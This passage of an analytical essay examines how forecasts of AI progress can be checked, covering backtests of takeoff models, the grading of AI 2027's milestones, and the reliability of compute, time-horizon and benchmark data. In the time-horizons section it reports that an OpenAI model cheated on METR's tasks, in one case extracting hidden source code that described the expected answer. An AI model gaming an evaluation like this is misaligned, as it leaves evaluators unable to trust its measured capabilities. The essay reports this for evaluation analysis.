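His equations show that a backtest could detect little. The share of research tasks that AI can automate follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of effective compute. He expects effective compute to grow 13-fold a year in the near term (2.6-fold from compute times 5-fold from software). At the midpoints of his parameter ranges, the share is 37.5% in January 2026. Running the sigmoid backward at the same growth rate gives 20% in January 2025, 9% in January 2024 and 0.3% in January 2020.

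Automating 20% of tasks lets the same researchers do about 1.25 times as much on the remaining ones. But extra labour has strongly diminishing returns in the model, so software progress speeds up by only about 5%. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ from one another by far more than 5%. A hindcast from 2020 to 2025 could therefore match the record perfectly without showing whether the feedback from automation to software progress is real.

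The parts of the model that describe human research are easier to check. Kwa assumes that software efficiency S grows according to

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

where R is research output and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. His range for β is 0.3 to 1, and it is one of the two parameters that affect his dates most. Suppose that the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew before 2026 at the rates he assumes for the following few years. With every parameter at its midpoint, including a β of 0.65, running the equation backward makes software efficiency fall to zero around the start of 2024, which is impossible. Only a β below about 0.5 avoids this problem at every past date. The exact limit depends on how fast researchers and compute really grew, but even this simple backcast casts doubt on much of the range.

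Some takeoff models can't be tested against past data because they simulate a period that hasn't started. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a simulation that begins only after AI has fully automated AI research. Other models have already been adjusted to fit the one outcome they could be tested on. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* adjusts its distribution of compute requirements to account for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP not having produced transformative AI, so matching that outcome doesn't count as a successful prediction.

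Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, which also includes AI's effects on the wider economy, simulate the years before full automation, so a hindcast of either is possible in principle. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE's median parameters give AGI in 2034, but it doesn't mention a hindcast of either model. Crox's reruns of Davidson's model with corrected inputs were also forecasts.

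### What a hindcast from 2015 or 2020 would need

The modeller would first have to choose between two versions of the test. In one, the modeller supplies the actual changes in spending, chip prices and research staff after the start date, and the model calculates the results, which tests its equations. In the other, the modeller forecasts those inputs from data available at the start date. This tests the whole forecast but makes it harder to tell whether an error came from the inputs or the equations.

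A run of Davidson's model from 2020 would probably fail the second test. His default settings imply that effective compute grows about 100-fold in five years (2.5⁵), while Alexander's figures give growth of about 140,000-fold (10.7⁵). Supplying the actual growth in training compute would remove much of the error, but the default rate of algorithmic progress would still leave the result about 80 times too low, unless the real growth in research investment raised that rate. Neither run would be a true hindcast, because Davidson chose his settings in 2023.

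The capability inputs are harder to reconstruct. A modeller in 2020 could have taken compute requirements from Cotra's draft report and a rate of algorithmic progress from Hernandez and Brown's work on ImageNet. Neither source existed in 2015, and METR's time horizons didn't exist at either date. A version of the December 2025 model that started in mid-2020 would have only GPT-2 and GPT-3 to set its trend, both measured years later on tasks that METR designed with newer systems in mind.

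Other parameters are based on opinion. For example, Epoch AI's Direct Approach includes a factor for how quickly trained human judges can tell a model's text from a person's. The factor's median of 53 comes from an internal poll, and there is no way to know what the same poll would have shown in 2015.

Old published forecasts avoid these problems because their authors could not know what came later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions several early forecasts based on the computing power of the brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this a surprisingly good record. However, only the 2010 date has passed, and that prediction was wrong. The others look good mainly because they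 match current forecasts.

The most useful period for testing the feedback has just begun. In a discussion of his model, Kwa suggested comparing how much AI sped up research at the start of 2025 and the start of 2026. If AI automated at most 20% of the work at the first date and 37.5% at the second, automation is rising fast enough that he would give less weight to the latest dates from the December 2025 model, though he wouldn't dismiss them. Lifland doubted that such data would narrow the forecasts much, because there is so little evidence about the current speed-up or the shape of its trend. They agreed that better measurements could make this approach preferable to time horizons by the end of 2026.

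## What do interim milestones say about a long-range scenario?

Besides its timelines model, AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, contained dated milestones that anyone can check as the dates pass. It gave figures for benchmark scores, company revenue, compute and the speed of AI research. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

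The project treats this grade as a forecasting method in its own right. A forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, later measures how quickly events are following it, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the trajectory to match.

### The pace multiplier

Each prediction gets a multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress is on schedule, 2 means it is twice as fast and 0.5 means it is half as fast. In its simplest form,

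pace = time to reach a value in the scenario ÷ time it actually took

OpenAI's valuation is an easy milestone to check. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and it reached $500 billion that October, rather than in June as in the scenario. The increase took six months instead of two, so the actual pace was about one third of the scenario's.

Lifland reported the project's own grade for valuation as 44% in a comment on a review of AI 2027 in the newsletter Second Thoughts. Rounding to whole months could explain the difference. Depending on the day, June is 59 to 88 days after 3 April and October is 181 to 211 days after, so the pace could be from 28% to 49%. A grade based on such a short period is imprecise even when everyone agrees on the facts.

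AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Because the record never reached the predicted score, progress has to be measured by linear interpolation, which puts it 19% of the way there. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey had also been too optimistic about this benchmark.

### How the weights change the total

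The February grade covers 15 predictions, seven of them about compute. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. AI Futures Project preferred to combine the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave totals between 58% and 66%.

Compute growth was mostly on schedule, so counting it seven times raises the average. If the seven compute predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged 53% to produce a mean of 75%. Giving compute a weight of one fifth instead of seven fifteenths would then lower the mean to 62%.

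The project says it gives compute less weight because most of its uncertainty about dates comes from how capable an AI will be for a given amount of compute, and capabilities can be tracked directly. The seven predictions also overlap, since a company that builds more data centres than expected will probably exceed several of them at once. The argument is sound, and the weighting didn't make the scenario look more accurate, but the project presented the argument together with the results, so readers can't tell whether it would have chosen the same weights beforehand.

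The largest training run is the main uncertainty within the compute category. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's public model in late 2025 took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, fifty times as much as GPT-4. The project's best guess is that no company had by then done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which was released in February 2025. This guess is very uncertain because little is known about companies' training compute.

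OpenAI's annualised revenue was ahead of schedule, reaching about $20 billion compared with a prediction of $18 billion. Lifland explained that the project averaged the grades for revenue and valuation to get a combined grade of 80%, so the grade for revenue alone must have been about 116%. The grades for these two measures of commercial success therefore differed by more than 70 percentage points.

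Valuations caught up with the scenario within months. In the same discussion, Lifland judged them about on trend, close to the $1 trillion that AI 2027 had predicted for April 2026. He relied on secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies. Another commenter preferred official valuations, which put OpenAI at $852 billion.

### When the starting estimate moves

The lowest grade that Lifland and Kokotajlo discussed, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts considered this the most important part of the forecast and argued that the 65% total mainly reflected metrics with little direct connection to real-world capabilities.

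Kokotajlo replied that the 17% doesn't mean research speed-up grew at 17% of the expected rate. In July 2025, three months after AI 2027 came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The project then lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario, so progress measured from that original estimate was almost zero.

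A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a scenario has AI making research 10% faster in April and 40% faster in December, but new evidence suggests that the true figures were 3% and 12%. The speed-up doubled twice in both cases, so growth was on schedule if measured from the revised April figure of 3%. If the original 10% is kept as the starting point, the speed-up rose only to 12%, about a quarter of a doubling, or 13% of the scenario's pace.

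The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If growth is on schedule from a lower start, every later milestone in this example arrives about seven months late. If growth is at 13% of the expected pace, the delay keeps increasing. At 17% of the expected pace, AI 2027's superhuman coder would arrive in 2036 instead of March 2027. Kokotajlo's account fits a fixed delay better, so the multiplier is a poor summary of this error. Including it in the average made progress relative to the scenario look slower than it was.

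The grade also depends on very weak data. A reader pointed out that METR's trial was the only study that timed people at work, and that the other estimates were self-reports. In its replies to readers, AI Futures Project agreed that it lacked good estimates and said the grade was arguably too harsh.

### Which curve was the prediction?

METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph that the team originally shared. That graph contained an error. Both comparisons use the same observations, but rescaling the March 2027 date for the superhuman coder gives February 2027 with the first ratio and March 2028 with the second.

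A grader could reasonably use either curve. The central trajectory shows what the model implied, so it is the better choice for testing whether the model works. But readers saw the graph, and those who relied on it expected faster progress. Even without the drawing error, a grader would have had some choice of trajectory, because the model produces many and the project picked a central one among those that reach the superhuman coder in March 2027.

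The next milestone, for the end of 2026, has the same problem. A central trajectory from the old model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. A trajectory that the team built by hand in its newer model, also to match the speed of AI 2027, gives about a year, which is about 17 times as long. A reader asked which of the two was the prediction. The valuation milestone is similarly ambiguous, since the February post says the leading company reaches $2.5 trillion in 2026, while Lifland later gave $3 trillion for December.

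Forecasters can prevent such disputes by naming a single curve as the prediction when they publish it. They also need to state which version of a benchmark counts and what happens if its maintainers revise the data. If they later find an error, they can publish a corrected curve with the original and report both grades, as AI Futures Project did here.

### The grade through 2026

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) still used a pace of 65% in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and said this would put the Automated Coder in 2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which metrics they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. AI Futures Project's list of posts showed no newer estimate by early October.

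These grades are cumulative averages since April 2025, so they understate a recent acceleration. The 65% grade at the end of 2025 means events had covered 5.8 months of the scenario, and the 75% grade in mid-August 2026 means they had covered 12.3. Events therefore covered 6.5 months of the scenario in the 7.5 months between those dates, or 87% of the scenario's pace.

Part of the rise may come from changes in what the project graded. In August it dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result. It also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company for lack of data, and it estimated research speed-up separately for public and internal AI systems. Regrading the February predictions under the August rules would show how much of the rise came from these changes.

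The worst result in August was for public salience, where a survey showed no increase in how much AI was on people's minds. The forecasters wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader trusted the survey over their impression, because the people the forecasters meet are unusually interested in AI. Someone else suggested that public awareness has no bearing on how fast capabilities grow. One forecaster accepted that they perhaps should have left salience out, which would have raised the estimated pace and brought the forecast date forward. That correction is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if they had made it before they knew the result.

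Outside reviewers have mostly found that events resemble the scenario but are running behind it. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, "late by weeks, not months". The difference between this and a pace of 65% is smaller than it sounds, because a short delay so early in the scenario changes the ratio a lot. A milestone due at the end of August that arrives at the end of September has a pace of 83%, and at 65% it would have arrived in late November. The review also compared a prediction for OSWorld, a test of computer use, with results from its successor, OSWorld-Verified. The author acknowledged the switch after a reader noticed it, but considered the two tests interchangeable.

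The newsletter Second Thoughts was more sceptical. It agreed that AI companies' revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but found it low for systems as capable as benchmark scores suggest. It attributed the difference to AI's uneven abilities and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave more weight to the growth of revenue, which by then had moved further ahead of the scenario.

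### From a pace to a takeoff date

In AI 2027, takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. To shift these dates, one divides the time from 3 April 2025 to each of them by the pace. The table does this for the main grades:

| Pace | Where it comes from | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest total across categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
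| 65% | February, headline grade | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | February, mean of predictions; August, working figure | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | August, top of range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The 65% row reproduces the project's own result of late 2027 to mid-2029. Across all grades, the start of takeoff varies by about 13 months.

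The calculation assumes that one pace applies to everything and will continue. AI Futures Project doubts that it will continue, because it expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow. To allow for this, it set its newer model to match the stretched dates with no slowdown in those inputs, then turned the slowdown back on. This moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment is subject to the newer model's uncertainties. That model also leaves out the automation of hardware research, which would shorten takeoff.

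A more serious problem is that the graded period contains very little of the process that is supposed to drive takeoff. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario is mainly about AI getting better at coding. The feedback from AI research to better AI becomes strong only in 2027. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* accepted nearly everything up to that point, but began to disagree at Agent-2, a fictional AI that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 give such a sceptic no reason to believe the rest of the scenario.

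Even the time-horizon grade is a weak test of the later curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and there is no research speed-up, the April 2025 model's superexponential curve rises 4.3-fold in nine months and its exponential curve rises 4-fold. Measurements at the end of 2025 could not distinguish the two, but after two years the superexponential horizon is nearly four times as long as the exponential one.

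One argument for stretching takeoff along with the earlier dates is that the two may be correlated. Lifland told Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he expects them to be, because both depend on how much capability AI developers get from a given amount of compute and research. If coding automation comes late, each advance is probably harder than the scenario assumed, and takeoff should be slower too. This is a reason to lengthen takeoff, but it doesn't justify using the same factor for both.

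Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in August, moving his forecast for the Automated Coder only one month earlier because of the 75% pace. He was more impressed that the result agreed with three other extrapolations, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue. But AI 2027's grade is itself partly an average of time horizons, research speed-up and revenue, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods used different data.

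A pace below 100% can still be faster than the scenario's writers expected. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, which corresponds to a pace of between 34% and 41%, so 65% was faster than he expected.

### Grading a story

AI Futures Project judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Some of its verdicts rest on clear evidence. The scenario placed the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project conceded that the real lead was no more than two months. In August it conceded a larger miss, as there was no sign that China's government was consolidating the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026.

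Other predictions were too vague to be proven wrong. The scenario said that developers would update their models "frequently" with additional data, and the project counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent. One reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have graded it a B or a B minus. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario introduces continual learning only in early 2027. His reading is consistent with the text, but the disagreement shows that the prediction fits very different outcomes. Other statements were already true in April 2025, such as the description of how companies train models to follow written rules. The project acknowledged that this was an easy prediction.

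A prediction can also be right about events while depending on a system that doesn't exist. Much of the text for late 2025 describes Agent-1, an AI that is very good at helping with research. A reader inferred from the April 2025 graph that Agent-1 needed an 80% time horizon between a week and a month. No system had come close, yet the project graded most of the statements about Agent-1 as correct. Another reader objected to the project's verdict that bioweapon capabilities were on track. The project had cited the stricter risk levels that OpenAI and Anthropic had assigned to their models, but the reader noted that the companies had done so as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

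The way the team wrote the scenario, as Lifland describes it, makes grading even harder. They tried to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail, knowing that many details were individually unlikely. Lifland put the probability of the specific goals they gave the AI at perhaps 10 or 20%. They also did not always choose the most likely next event. A story that did so would never include a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though such an event has a 52% chance of happening within two years. A missed detail is therefore weak evidence about the team's judgement unless they also published its probability.

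Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written before ChatGPT, shows how such problems affect a forecaster's reputation. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. Alexander had rewritten drafts of AI 2027 to make it more engaging, so he was not an independent judge. He also singled out the earlier scenario once it already looked good. We can't tell how much of its success was luck without knowing how many similar scenarios people wrote that year and how they fared.

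An overall impression can also hide specific failures. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021. Second Thoughts mistook this for an admission about AI 2027, and he had to explain that the newer scenario didn't depict such propaganda by mid-2026. Even for the 2021 scenario, the size of the error is unclear because "effective" has no agreed measure. Propaganda might change few votes but still reduce trust in the news, so two honest graders could disagree about whether the prediction had failed. To settle such cases, the author would have to name the survey or behaviour that counts before the outcome is known, and someone with no stake in the scenario would have to do the grading.

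## How reliable are the data that models are checked against?

Several of AI 2027's milestones were hard to grade because nobody outside AI companies knew the true values. Most checks on models of AI progress have this problem. Release dates are public, but training compute, algorithmic progress, time horizons and research speed-up are estimates, and errors in them can make a forecast look more or less accurate than it was.

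### Training compute

Developers rarely say how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its researchers fill the gap. If they know a language model's size and the amount of training data, they count the operations:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

If researchers know only the hardware used to train a model, they estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved, usually 30 to 50%. If they don't know the hardware either, they fit a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for models whose compute is known, then use it to estimate the compute from the model's scores.

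Epoch AI gives each of its compute estimates a 90% interval. The interval spans a factor of 3 in either direction when the developer has published the main details, 10 when an important detail is ambiguous, and 31 when the estimate is mostly informed guesswork, as with GPT-4. Epoch AI also tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

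Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute depend heavily on the method used. Epoch AI's list of models trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, apparently based on benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI started from the hardware, for which it had better evidence, and estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 30 to 50% of peak speed these figures imply between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a log-scale midpoint of 2.6 × 10²⁶. Even the bottom of this range, which uses the lowest value of every input, is above the benchmark-based estimate.

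Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's training compute therefore grew 1.8-fold a year using the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5, or 3.6-fold using the hardware-based one. Davidson's assumption of roughly twofold growth in physical compute would look about right at the first rate and far too low at the second.

For GPT-5, we have to infer even whether training compute rose or fell. Continuing the hundredfold growth of earlier generations would have required 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Developers had found ways to improve a model's reasoning after its main training run, which let them cut the main run roughly tenfold without losing performance.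 Benchmark scores can't settle the question, because reasoning models also do extra computation when they answer.

Training compute also has no agreed definition. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. If experiments are counted as well, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on all research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. When a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute used to train the large model should count toward the smaller model's total.

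Analysts must also choose which systems to follow. Epoch AI reports that the compute of the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year, yet most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. A forecast of twofold annual growth would be much too low if checked against the largest runs and too high if checked against the best models.

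### Algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much of AI's improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. The threefold annual rate used earlier to judge Cotra and Davidson is based on work by Ho, Besiroglu and others in 2024, who measured how well language models predict text. The combined benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 gives a rate of about sixfold a year.

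In that later work, a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family that shared the same algorithms and data. Only three families, all made by Meta and with four models each, had enough data. The researchers then calculated b for the other models and measured how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With average values, this factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

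Because k is in the exponent, small differences between the families have a large effect:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |
| Average | 0.168 | 6× | 9× |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

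The second-to-last column follows the models that were the most capable when they came out. The last column follows those with the highest b, which can be small models that do well for their size. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, estimated about sixtyfold by looking at how fast the compute needed to catch up with an existing capability falls. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models. The higher rates may therefore be accurate for followers but overstate how fast the leaders' algorithms improve.

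The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can determine whether Cotra's model has already failed. Her median estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI was 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020, effective compute would reach that median in 2032 with threefold algorithmic progress a year and in 2029 with sixfold. With sixtyfold progress a year, it would have reached the median in 2025, when transformative AI did not arrive.

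Ho and colleagues' equation calculates growth in effective compute from growth in capability, so an analyst can't use the result as independent evidence that effective compute predicts capability. Frontier capability on their scale rose by 0.55 units a year. For any given k, effective compute must then have grown by a factor of about e^(0.55/k) a year, however the growth divides between compute and algorithms. With the average k, that is about 26-fold a year, more than twice the rate in Alexander's and Crox's comparisons. If the figure for training compute is revised down, the estimate of algorithmic progress rises to compensate, and the total stays the same.

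### Time horizons

METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to do each task, and those times are uncertain. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where METR's researchers had to estimate the length instead, as they did for most tasks of eight hours or more, 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4.

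Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's tasks as contrived and the sample of people who do them as small and biased. METR says its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, because the professionals it hires start without that background. If they take twice as long as such an expert on every task, all the horizons are twice as long as they should be. Halving the horizons leaves the doubling time unchanged, but AI then reaches any given horizon one doubling time later.

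Other errors mainly affect the strongest systems. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of the curve for a system that can do most of the tasks. Anything that flattens the curve then lengthens the estimated horizon. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation flattened the curves by penalizing steep ones. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier systems less.

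METR tried further changes on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the March correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Using only tasks METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

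The horizon in the second row is shorter even though the system solves more tasks, because a few failures on very easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and removing them lets it fall more steeply. The drop in the fourth row comes mostly from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

To correct for noise in the task lengths, METR added more random errors to them, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without errors. METR warns against relying on the exact result, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

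GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, exposed a bigger problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
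| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The first and last figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

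METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading systems, based partly on OpenAI's other benchmark results and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge risk, but it would be circular to use the conclusion to check whether the trend had continued, because the trend was part of the evidence for it.

These problems are likely to grow. METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated in a progress report for February.

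### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score looks like a plain count of solved problems, but some of the problems may be faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in about 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives rates of 43% for the three easier tiers and 40% for the hardest. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI uses the corrected version where it can and otherwise rescales the old scores:

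adjusted score = (reported score) ÷ (1 − error rate)

The AI 2025 survey's median forecast for the best system's score on FrontierMath was 40%, close to the published 40.7%. But adjusting for the benchmark's 43% error rate implies that the system solved about 71% of the sound problems. This figure is approximate because the adjustment assumes that no system gets credit for a faulty problem.

Faults in SWE-bench Verified may also change how we should judge the forecasts from the survey and the trend model, which both seemed too high. Epoch AI's view that faults hadn't held the score down relied on an error rate of 5 to 10%, which now looks too low. OpenAI's February 2026 audit examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could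 pass those tests legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, which is below the forecasts of 87% and 88% and close to the record of 80.9%.

Such a limit is possible even though models have solved 87% of the problems at least once. The audit also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems, and a model that reproduces the published fix can pass a test that rejects other correct answers. A faulty test may also accept some correct solutions and reject others.

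Combining benchmarks averages out some of these faults but makes the measures less independent. Epoch AI's index now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so when both speed up, part of the agreement comes from shared data. The index also uses each model's best score across settings, such as how long the model may reason, so a developer that publishes more settings has more chances of a high score.

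### How much AI speeds up research

Survey and experimental results differ most on research speed-up. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when it was allowed. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. AI Futures Project cites a survey of Anthropic's technical staff in which the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed.

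METR's result and Anthropic's survey could both be right, since they cover different people, tasks and tools. METR's programmers used early-2025 AI tools on projects they knew well, while Anthropic's staff answered later and had better models. But METR's result shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which makes any survey hard to trust. A reader of AI Futures Project's grading post pointed out that individual estimates in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

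Trials take months to run, so AI may have improved by the time the results appear. Programmers who depend on AI may also refuse to join a study that sometimes forbids it, which would leave out those who benefit most.

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would not show how much it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI doubles coding speed. Research then takes three quarters as long, so it goes 1.33 times as fast. If the researcher also has to wait for computers to finish experiments, the gain is smaller. Takeoff models need the speed-up of research, and nobody has measured it outside the companies.

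### How one revised value changes a trend

With two systems, the fitted doubling time is

doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4. METR revised both horizons in January 2026, which makes it possible to see what each revision does:

| Values used | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 188 days |
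| GPT-5 revised | 5.4 minutes | 214 minutes | 165 days |
| GPT-4 revised | 3.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 165 days |
| Both revised | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 148 days |

The estimated doubling time fell by more than a fifth, although neither system changed. Extended from GPT-5, the lines reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in October 2028 with the original values and in November 2027 with the revised ones.

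The uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol has a much larger effect. METR published its evaluation of the model 323 days after GPT-5's release. Measured over that interval from GPT-5's revised horizon, the doubling time is 194 days if cheating counts as failure, 75 days if METR leaves it out, and under 52 days if it counts as success. The first implies slower progress than METR's recent trend and the other two imply faster progress, so the scoring rule determines whether progress seems to have slowed or sped up.

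A regression on many systems is steadier, but the first and last ones still have the most influence. If one system's log horizon changes by δ, the slope changes by

δ × (x − x̄) ÷ S

where x is the system's release date, x̄ is the average date, and S is the sum of all the squared distances from that average. A revision to a system in the middle of the period hardly affects the slope. But the March correction, the noise in long tasks and the cheating problem mainly affect the newest systems, at the end of the line, where errors do the most damage.

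### Why noise in an input flattens a slope

Random errors in the quantity being predicted add scatter to a regression but don't bias its slope. Random errors in the input do. They spread the points out sideways while the outcomes stay the same, so the fitted line becomes flatter. For a straight line and errors unrelated to the true values,

fitted slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

on average in a large sample, where V is the variance of the true inputs and E is the variance of the errors.

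A trend over time escapes this problem because release dates are known exactly. A regression of capability on training compute doesn't. The table converts Epoch AI's three confidence levels into errors on a log scale, assuming a normal distribution, and shows what share of the true slope would remain. The columns differ in how widely the models' true compute varies, measured by its standard deviation:

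| Typical error in compute (90% interval) | Varies by one order of magnitude | Varies by half an order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 92% | 75% |
| Factor of 10 | 73% | 40% |
| Factor of 31 | 55% | 23% |

The bias is worse when models are similar in size, as leading models released in the same year tend to be. A slope that is too flat makes compute look less useful than it is, so the analyst attributes too much progress to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues limited this by estimating k from models whose size and training data Meta had published, though that left them with very few models.

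Estimating a model's compute from its benchmark scores causes a different bias. If a model scores well because of better algorithms, the method assigns it too much compute, so scores and compute will appear correlated even if they aren't. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of any analysis of how compute affects benchmark scores.

The same flattening affects METR's success curves because the length of each task is uncertain. Shallower curves make 80% horizons too short for most systems and 50% horizons too long for systems near the limit of the tasks. METR found little effect on 50% horizons for systems released before Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting for the noise would therefore lower the latest 50% horizons and leave earlier ones nearly unchanged, so growth would look slower.

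### Using the data as they stood

Economists have long had to deal with revised data, because statistical offices publish a first estimate of a quarter's output and then change it, sometimes years later. In *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001), Dean Croushore and Tom Stark collected snapshots, or "vintages", of the figures for the US economy as they stood in each quarter since late 1965. To see how well a method would have worked in 1975, an economist can fit it to the numbers forecasters had then.

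Models of AI progress need the same kind of archive. METR has part of one, since it still publishes its original horizons alongside the revised ones and keeps a dated list of changes. A backtest that starts in late February 2026 should use the horizons from before the 3 March correction, even though they were too high, because a forecaster at the time would have used them.

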